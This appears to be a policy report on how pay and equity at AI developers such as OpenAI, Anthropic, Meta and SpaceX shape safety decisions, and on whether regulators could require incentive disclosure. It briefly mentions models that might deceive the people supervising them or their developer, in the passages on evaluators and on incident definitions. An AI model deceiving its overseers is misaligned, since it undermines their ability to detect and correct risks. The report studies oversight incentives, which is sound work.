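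Nobody can tell how much the money influenced the employees, since many were also loyal to Altman and the board explained its decision badly. But the episode shows that a board with legal power over a company can lose a dispute if the staff can leave together, and equity gives staff a reason to side with whoever seems most likely to protect its value. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Anthropic's trust has different formal powers from OpenAI's board, but the company's employees also hold a great deal of stock.

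In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. He said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have existed. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

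Economic theory suggests putting more of people's pay at risk so that they take care. OpenAI's agreements also put pay at risk, but they made it depend on people keeping quiet. An executive who hides a danger and an employee who reveals one can both breach their contracts, and the company decides whom to punish. An AI developer that makes shares forfeitable for safety failures therefore needs an explicit exception for people who report problems. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to promise not to withhold vested pay from people who raise concerns about risk.

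OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters.

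That is a stronger commitment than a general duty to balance interests. However, the wealth of OpenAI's foundation now depends on the share price. The foundation has a stake worth well over $100 billion and will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so a decision to hold back a product could reduce the money it has for its charitable work. Anthropic's trust has no stake in the company's profits.

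Altman received no shares in the reorganisation. He told US senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI and took only enough salary to qualify for health insurance. A chief executive without equity loses no share value when the company delays a launch. But Altman has invested in other companies that do business with OpenAI, and he may care about winning the race to powerful AI for reasons other than money.

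OpenAI has not published the terms on which its other executives earn their shares, so those terms could include safety conditions unknown outside the company. Boston 25 News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was also heading for a public share offering. A prospectus would have to describe the pay of its top executives, but not that of most people who build and test its models.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

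Alphabet reported $10.9 million in pay for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2025, including $8.8 million for security. The figure was $213.9 million if it included changes in the value of shares he had not yet earned, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. Most of Pichai's 2022 share award depended on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compared with those of other S&P 100 companies. Alphabet does not report the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so his terms could include safety goals that investors never see.

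Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has for years taken a salary of $1 and no bonus or share awards. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports the settlement but mentions no cut in any executive's pay and no new safety condition. This is weak evidence that the settlement didn't change executive pay, since a brief news account could easily omit such a term.

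The settlement still costs Zuckerberg money as a shareholder. He owns about 13% of Meta, so his part of the maximum payment would be roughly $2.3 billion. No safety bonus at Boeing, Microsoft or PG&E puts a comparable sum at risk. But the payment came long after the decisions that led to it, and Zuckerberg will remain one of the richest people in the world. Meta also settled only because the harm led to a legal claim against it.

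In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, added a broad goal to its annual bonus plan, progress on the major social issues facing the internet, but gave it no fixed weight. Seven years later, the company was paying to settle concerns about children, which suggests that the goal did not solve that problem, although nobody knows what would have happened without it.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, ties the pay of its chief executive, Elon Musk, to much more ambitious goals. Musk received $54,080 in 2025, but SpaceX also gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before it went public in June 2026. Gerut reports that both awards depend on the company's market value, and that one also requires a human colony on Mars while the other requires data centres in space. The Straits Times reports that the Mars award requires SpaceX to reach a value of $7.5 trillion and put a million people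 on the planet.

The data-centre award rewards Musk for building more computing capacity. Neither article mentions a condition on the safety of xAI's models. Because the awards pay only if the company becomes enormously valuable, they can make a bad gamble attractive, like the options in the earlier example. But Musk's existing shares give him a reason for caution, since he would lose a lot if SpaceX failed.

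AI goals in other companies' bonuses also tend to encourage speed. Haggerty's 2% is only about 50 US public companies, and most of them reward AI adoption. An executive with such a goal has a reason to approve a new tool before testing is finished. Microsoft's 10% weight for security is closer to a safety goal, but it covers the security of the company's systems and products in general.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

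Before a developer releases a model, some of its staff test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could deceive the people supervising it. One proposal is to pay these evaluators entirely in cash. Suppose an evaluator holds $4.5 million in unvested shares and finds a problem that would delay a launch and lower the share price by 2%. Reporting it would cost the evaluator $90,000, whereas an evaluator with no shares would lose nothing and could consider only whether the evidence justifies a delay.

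Other fields already limit how far people can profit from what they check. US rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and the Financial Stability Board's standards apply a similar principle to banks' risk staff. Anthropic applies the same principle to the chair of its trust. None of this shows that evaluators with shares hide problems, and no study has compared evaluators whom AI developers pay in cash with those they pay in shares.

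One objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is the cost. Anthropic valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025 and, less than a year later, sold them to the public for $83. An evaluator paid only in cash would have missed the almost fivefold gain that colleagues with shares received. Unless the company offered a lot of cash to compensate, its best evaluators might move to teams that receive shares, leaving it with evaluators who are more independent but less capable.

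Owning shares can also give an evaluator some reason to prevent a serious accident, because the developer's share price would probably fall after one. This argument is strongest for accidents that soon become public and that the company has to pay for. It fails for harm that exceeds the company's value, as it does for executives, and for dangers that stay hidden until after the evaluator has sold the shares.

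Evaluators who joined early may already own millions of dollars in shares, so paying them in cash from now on would barely reduce their financial interest in the share price. To reduce it further, the company would have to ask them to sell shares, which staff at Anthropic mostly cannot do until the restrictions on sales expire. It could assign the evaluations to newer staff instead, but they would know less about its models.

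Paying evaluators in cash does not make them independent of their employer either. Their managers still decide their promotions, and the executives who receive their findings still own shares. An honest warning achieves little if the people who decide on release can ignore it. Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems, and thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host them. But they depend on the developer for access and may hesitate to annoy a company whose models they hope to test again.

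The proposal makes the most sense for the few people who must approve a release. A company that can raise $81 billion in one share sale can easily afford to pay a dozen people generously in cash. Extending the proposal to everyone who works on safety would cost far more, and many researchers who study how models work have no say over when the company releases them.

### Whether a mission structure can replace safety pay

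A public benefit corporation may give up profit for its mission, but the law rarely forces it to. In Delaware, a decision by its directors generally stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a sensible person might approve. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict when a director weighs profit against the public purpose. Only shareholders, and not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

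Defenders can answer that permission to delay a profitable model is valuable, because directors of an ordinary company may fear that shareholders will sue them for doing so. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities. Investors cannot vote out founders who hold a majority of votes. If those founders are as committed to safety as they say, their independence could protect the public better than a safety bonus worth a few percent of pay. That protection would depend on the founders' judgement, which is hard for outsiders to check.

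Critics think competition will override good intentions. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic considers AI that helps build better AI central to its business, expects to lose to rivals without it, and will not slow down on its own. If that is right, even a founder who cared nothing for money might decide to race, and changing how executives earn their shares would not remove the competitive pressure.

Companies controlled by foundations, such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg and drug maker Novo Nordisk, offer some evidence on mission structures. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that such companies survive longer, borrow more cautiously and replace their managers less often than other companies. This fits the idea that an owner with no personal interest in quick profits will take fewer financial risks. But founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable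 and successful, which would explain some of these results.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in 2013 that foundation-owned companies were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This suggests an advantage for Anthropic's trust, whose members do not work for the company, over control by founders who run the company. Neither study measured accidents or harm to the public, so the evidence is much more about good business management than safety.

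A charitable foundation with a controlling vote will sometimes use it to push for better commercial results, and can be as impatient as any other shareholder when the value of its holding falls. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and its other independent directors said they would leave after the company's foundation demanded that the board change faster than they wanted. The foundation acted because the company was losing ground to competitors.

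Safety conditions on pay would affect decisions that a board or a trust never sees, such as whether an engineer reports a suspicious test result, but they would have the least effect on the people with the most power. After its July 2026 grants, Anthropic owed each of the Amodeis about 4.6 million stock units, including those left from 2025, which would be worth roughly $406 million at the November price. Cancelling all of them would have cost Dario Amodei about 2% of his fortune in the company. Typical employees, who do not decide when to release a model, may have most of their wealth in unvested shares.

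## Whether regulators could use incentive disclosure to oversee AI developers

An incentive disclosure rule would make AI developers tell a regulator or the public what they reward their executives and key staff for. Laws in California, New York and Illinois and an EU code of practice call for developers of the most advanced AI models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The state rules on these explanations do not mention pay, and the EU code mentions incentives only in an example. However, New York's regulator could probably ask about pay without a new law.

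### What present law covers

The EU comes closest to covering pay. In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". One of the code's seven examples of how to do this is setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Because this is only an example, a developer could probably comply without changing anyone's pay. The example also concerns staff who assess and reduce risks, a group that may not include a sales chief with a bonus for an early launch.

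The code also encourages developers to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put hard-to-measure work in a separate job, but it achieves less if that executive owns the same shares as those who do run research or product development.

The EU's AI Office can ask for records of a developer's model designs, tests, safety measures and key decisions about risk. Pay plans are not on the list, but the office could argue that a plan is relevant if the developer cites it as evidence of a healthy risk culture. METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, published an outline of a safety framework that has a section on risk culture, where a developer could describe its incentives. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose not to follow the code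 and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their "internal governance practices", which could include pay but does not have to. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks. A company that claimed to reward caution while mainly paying for speed might therefore break the law.

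New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a similar framework. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office called DIGIT. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. These powers probably allow DIGIT to ask about pay, but a developer could object in court that the act lists only basic facts for the statement, such as the company's owners, offices and contacts.

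Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including how the developer empowers the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the head of safety loses money by delaying a release, but the act does not require auditors to ask this.

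State rules on pay might not last. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and has called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

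Some proposals for regulating AI developers could cover executive pay. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that regulators should supervise large developers as companies, including their procedures and activities, rather than concentrate on individual models. They did not endorse particular requirements, but a company's pay plan would fit better under this approach than under a rule about one model.

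### Four claims behind the case for disclosure

The case for disclosure depends on four claims:

1. Incentives affect decisions about safety.
2. Documents reveal those incentives.
3. A regulator can interpret the documents and act on them.
4. The benefits exceed the costs.

Disclosures about pay are useful to a regulator only if pay affects decisions. Even then, the regulator will miss the important rewards if they are informal and don't appear in the disclosures.

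### Founders who are already rich

In a June 2024 open letter quoted by the California Assembly, current and former employees of some AI developers wrote that AI companies have strong "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They doubted that special corporate structures would solve the problem.

But a bonus can hardly influence founders like Anthropic's, who gain or lose far more from a 1% change in the share price.

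This objection is stronger against safety bonuses than against disclosure. If a founder's shares outweigh any possible bonus, a regulator needs to know that, because it should then rely on other safeguards, such as requiring approval from someone without shares. Many decisions also involve people with much less money, such as an engineer deciding whether to report a strange test result. Disclosure would reveal less about a founder who wants to win the race to powerful AI for reasons other than money.

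### Pressure that nobody writes down

A regulator that read only a company's formal bonus plan might miss other pressures on staff and conclude that the company had no problem. A manager can tell staff that a launch must not slip, or promote only people who never ask for a delay, and neither appears in a bonus plan. At Wells Fargo, staff who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses.

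The regulator could learn more by asking what happened to employees as well as what the incentive plan promised. Suppose 240 employees worked on releases over two years, and 40 of them recommended a delay at least once. The company promoted two of those 40 (5%) and 50 of the other 200 (25%). If every employee had a 25% chance of promotion, two or fewer of the 40 would be promoted only about once in a thousand times.

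The gap would justify interviews, but it would not prove that the company punished those 40 people, because they might work in teams with fewer senior jobs. The method also fails for very small groups. If only four people had recommended a delay, there would be a 32% chance that none of them were promoted, even without bias.

Surveys and confidential complaints can fill some of the gap. The EU code mentions anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and the Illinois act requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company.

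### No agreed measure of AI safety

AI developers have no agreed safety measure comparable to a refinery's count of leaks. The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, and most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A bonus for avoiding such incidents would pay out almost every year, even if the company was very careless.

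The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Paying evaluators for finding fewer cases of deception would give them a reason not to look for it.

A regulator therefore cannot easily tell whether a safety target is demanding. But even without knowing how safe a model is, it can see that a head of safety should not earn a bonus for an on-time launch. It can also ask about precautions, such as what share of planned tests staff completed before release or how many days evaluators had with the final model. Companies could manipulate these numbers too, for instance by planning fewer tests.

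Regulators also have few people to review what developers disclose. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code praised the AI Office's staff but said "they are not many" and constantly face urgent deadlines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. WRFA reported that New York's DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

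DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, so pay may be one of the easier subjects for it to oversee. In 2016, after the Wells Fargo scandal, the department told banks not to tie pay to measures such as the number of accounts opened unless they had effective controls. Its staff are therefore more likely to recognise when a bonus encourages dangerous behaviour than when an AI model is dangerous.

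DIGIT would find it harder to act on what it finds. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT collect information but not order a company to change a bonus. DIGIT could refer a false statement to the state's attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report, in which it could recommend that legislators ban a practice.

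### Plans written for show

The direct costs of disclosure would be small. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are developing the most advanced systems. If ten developers each spent $250,000 a year on their filings and the regulator spent $1.5 million a year checking them, the total would be $4 million a year. Disclosure would justify that cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points, or of a $10 billion disaster by 0.04 points. Nobody could measure such a small reduction, so the argument for disclosure depends more on its low cost than on any proven benefit.

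The larger problem may be that disclosure gives false reassurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI developer could likewise give safety a 30% weight in its bonus plan, then award everyone full marks on safety every year.

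A regulator can detect that trick if it collects both the plan and the amounts the company paid. Filings could also matter in court after an accident. US judges can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, which was common for tugboats at the time. A filing might similarly show that a developer was paying its head of safety to launch on time when it could easily have avoided this.

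The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to fix bad incentives, but also a reason to describe them vaguely. A useful disclosure form would therefore ask for specific amounts and roles, and leave little space for general statements about values.

### A filing for an invented developer

Suppose a private AI developer worth $100 billion plans to release a model by June 30, 2027. Four people must approve the release, and the first part of the developer's filing lists what each of them could gain.

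| | Chief executive | Head of product | Head of research | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of shares held | $6 billion | $80 million | $120 million | $40 million |
| Gain if the share price rises 1% | $60 million | $800,000 | $1.2 million | $400,000 |
| Bonus for release by June 30 | none | $1 million | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Bonus for revenue | none | $800,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
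| Bonus for safety | none | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

In late June, a test gives a worrying result, and repeating it would take two weeks. The delay would cost the three executives with bonuses a combined $1.8 million, more than twice the $700,000 they can earn for safety. The head of safety would lose $200,000 by asking for the delay. The regulator should ask why anyone who approves a release has a bonus tied to its date, and whether the company would still pay the bonus if safety concerns caused the delay.

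The chief executive has no bonus, so a form that covered only bonuses would make the chief executive look the least conflicted of the four. But if the delay lowered the share price by 1%, the chief executive would lose $60 million. Changing the bonus plan would not reduce that loss. The regulator should ask who can stop a release that the chief executive wants, and whether that person owns shares.

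The second part of the filing covers how the company applies its rules.

| Question | Invented answer | What the regulator should ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores the safety part of the bonus? | The chief executive, using a report from the head of product. The last three scores were 95%, 100% and 100%. | What would have scored 50%? Did anyone without shares check the report? |
| What did the board change after it set the targets? | It extended last year's release deadline by 30 days after a computer failure. | Would it also extend the deadline after a failed safety test? |
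| What extra shares did staff receive outside the plan? | $40 million within 60 days of the last launch, and $500,000 for finding serious faults. | Did anyone who argued for a delay receive shares? |
| When can the company cancel unpaid awards? | After fraud, or "serious harm to the company's reputation". | Does hiding a test result count? Could the rule apply to someone who reports a danger? |
| How does the company pay the people who test its models? | In the same mix of cash and shares as other staff. | How much would a tester lose if a finding delayed the launch? |

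The $40 million in extra shares is far larger than the bonuses in the first table. It might be a reasonable reward for hard work, but staff will have noticed what the company awarded it for. The rule on reputation is also risky, because reporting a danger to the authorities can embarrass a company. Given OpenAI's exit agreements, a regulator would have good reason to ask for a written exception for people who report problems.

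None of these answers proves misconduct, because revenue bonuses are common and an excellent safety team might deserve scores of 95% or more three years in a row. The filing mainly helps the regulator decide whom to interview and which records to request.

The company should file its plan before the year starts, because a later filing would come too late to influence the work. It could report changes to the plan within 30 days, the deadline the state laws already set for publishing changes to safety frameworks, and report the payouts after the year ends.

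### Reporting, publishing, approving or banning

A regulator could use this information in four ways.

| Power | What the regulator needs | Who can respond | Main weakness at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Staff who can spot conflicts of interest | The regulator | Nothing happens if the regulator is too busy |
| Publication | A standard form | Staff, investors and journalists | Rivals can use the figures to recruit staff |
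| Approval | A way to judge whether targets are demanding | The regulator, by rejecting the plan | No agreed measures of safety |
| Prohibition | A clear definition of the banned pay | The regulator, by penalising the company | Companies can reward the same conduct in another way |

Confidential reporting would be the easiest option for developers to accept, since it keeps individuals' pay out of the news. California made a similar compromise over SB 53. According to the California Legislature, amendments dropped the requirement that developers publish assessments of risks from internal use of their models, and required them to send the state confidential summaries instead. New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the public records law, but does not expressly exempt disclosure statements. Before asking developers about pay, DIGIT would need to settle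 whether journalists could obtain the answers.

Publishing incentives would let employees respond to them. Skilled AI staff can change jobs easily, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power they have when they threaten to leave together. Some might avoid a developer that paid its head of safety for fast launches. Publishing safety records made them more effective when people could compare them and act on them, but publishing executives' pay may have pushed pay up. A regulator could publish the pay rules and the weight on each goal while keeping individual amounts confidential.

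The power to approve pay plans is the least suitable one for an AI regulator for now. California approves utilities' pay plans and offers financial protection in return, and its regulator still struggles to recognise easy targets. An AI regulator would have even less to compare targets with. Kierans and colleagues suggest a comparable exchange for AI developers, in which those with certified safety practices would have their liability capped, as US nuclear operators have had since 1957. A cap might persuade companies to take part, but it would also leave their owners with less to lose from a disaster.

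A ban works best when it covers a specific kind of pay. A regulator could forbid companies to give anyone who approves releases a bonus tied to release dates, or to cancel the shares of people who report dangers. It could enforce both bans without measuring AI safety. A ban on all bonuses after a serious incident, like England's ban for water companies, would almost never apply, because the incidents defined in the state laws are so rare.

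Developers could get around a ban on release bonuses by granting shares a month after the launch. Enforcing a ban would therefore require developers to disclose all awards.

Disclosure alone cannot stop a dangerous release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks from AI. Combining confidential filings with a few narrow bans would partly address that concern, but a regulator would still need some power over releases when a company ignores its questions.

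### Private companies and parent companies

Securities rules are a poor basis for these filings because they leave out private companies and most of the staff at listed ones. Even if the hypothetical developer went public, the SEC's November proposal would usually let it not disclose what it pays its heads of product, research and safety.

The state AI laws apply to private and listed companies alike. New York already asks large private developers to name everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, 5% or more of the company. A founder with 4% of a company worth $500 billion would own $20 billion in shares but would not be on the list. Once the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%, so the list will often be empty. A pay filing should cover everyone who approves releases, however small their stake.

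A disclosure rule should also cover everyone who pays a developer's leaders. Google DeepMind's leaders, for example, may receive rewards from Alphabet, and a rule that covered only DeepMind would miss those rewards.

Another gap in the state laws is that they cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would have fallen below a similar threshold. They suggest covering companies according to their total spending on AI research or computing instead. That would suit a pay rule well, since a company usually develops its large and small models under the same executives and bonuses.

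### Who could check the answers

The Illinois law requires more checking than the other state laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law's main addition as independent verification, so that oversight does not rely only on documents that developers write themselves. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

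Auditing pay would be simpler than auditing AI safety. Ordinary accounting firms could already compare the filing with payroll records, the share register and board minutes. If the invented developer had left out the $40 million in extra shares, the accountants would find them in the share register. By contrast, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed yearly safety audits until 2030 to give AI auditing firms time to develop, according to the California Assembly.

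The developer would still choose the auditor, and could hire a more agreeable one the following year. The EU code's stricter definition of an independent outside evaluator excludes anyone who depends financially on the developer. A regulator could meet that standard by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. New York and Illinois already charge developers for the cost of administering their laws.

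Outside evaluators working inside the company could attend meetings and talk to staff, so they might notice things accountants would not, such as a manager allowing three days for a test that needed three weeks. They could also ask whether people who found problems thought doing so had hurt their careers. Because the evaluators would depend on the company for access, they should be able to report directly to the regulator.

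Regulators that place examiners inside a company also need them to follow up on problems. Large US banks have had government examiners on site for years. In 2017, the regulator of national banks reviewed its own supervision of Wells Fargo and found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive plans. The examiners discussed the complaints with the head of the retail bank but did not properly investigate the cause. The bank reached settlements over the false accounts in 2016.
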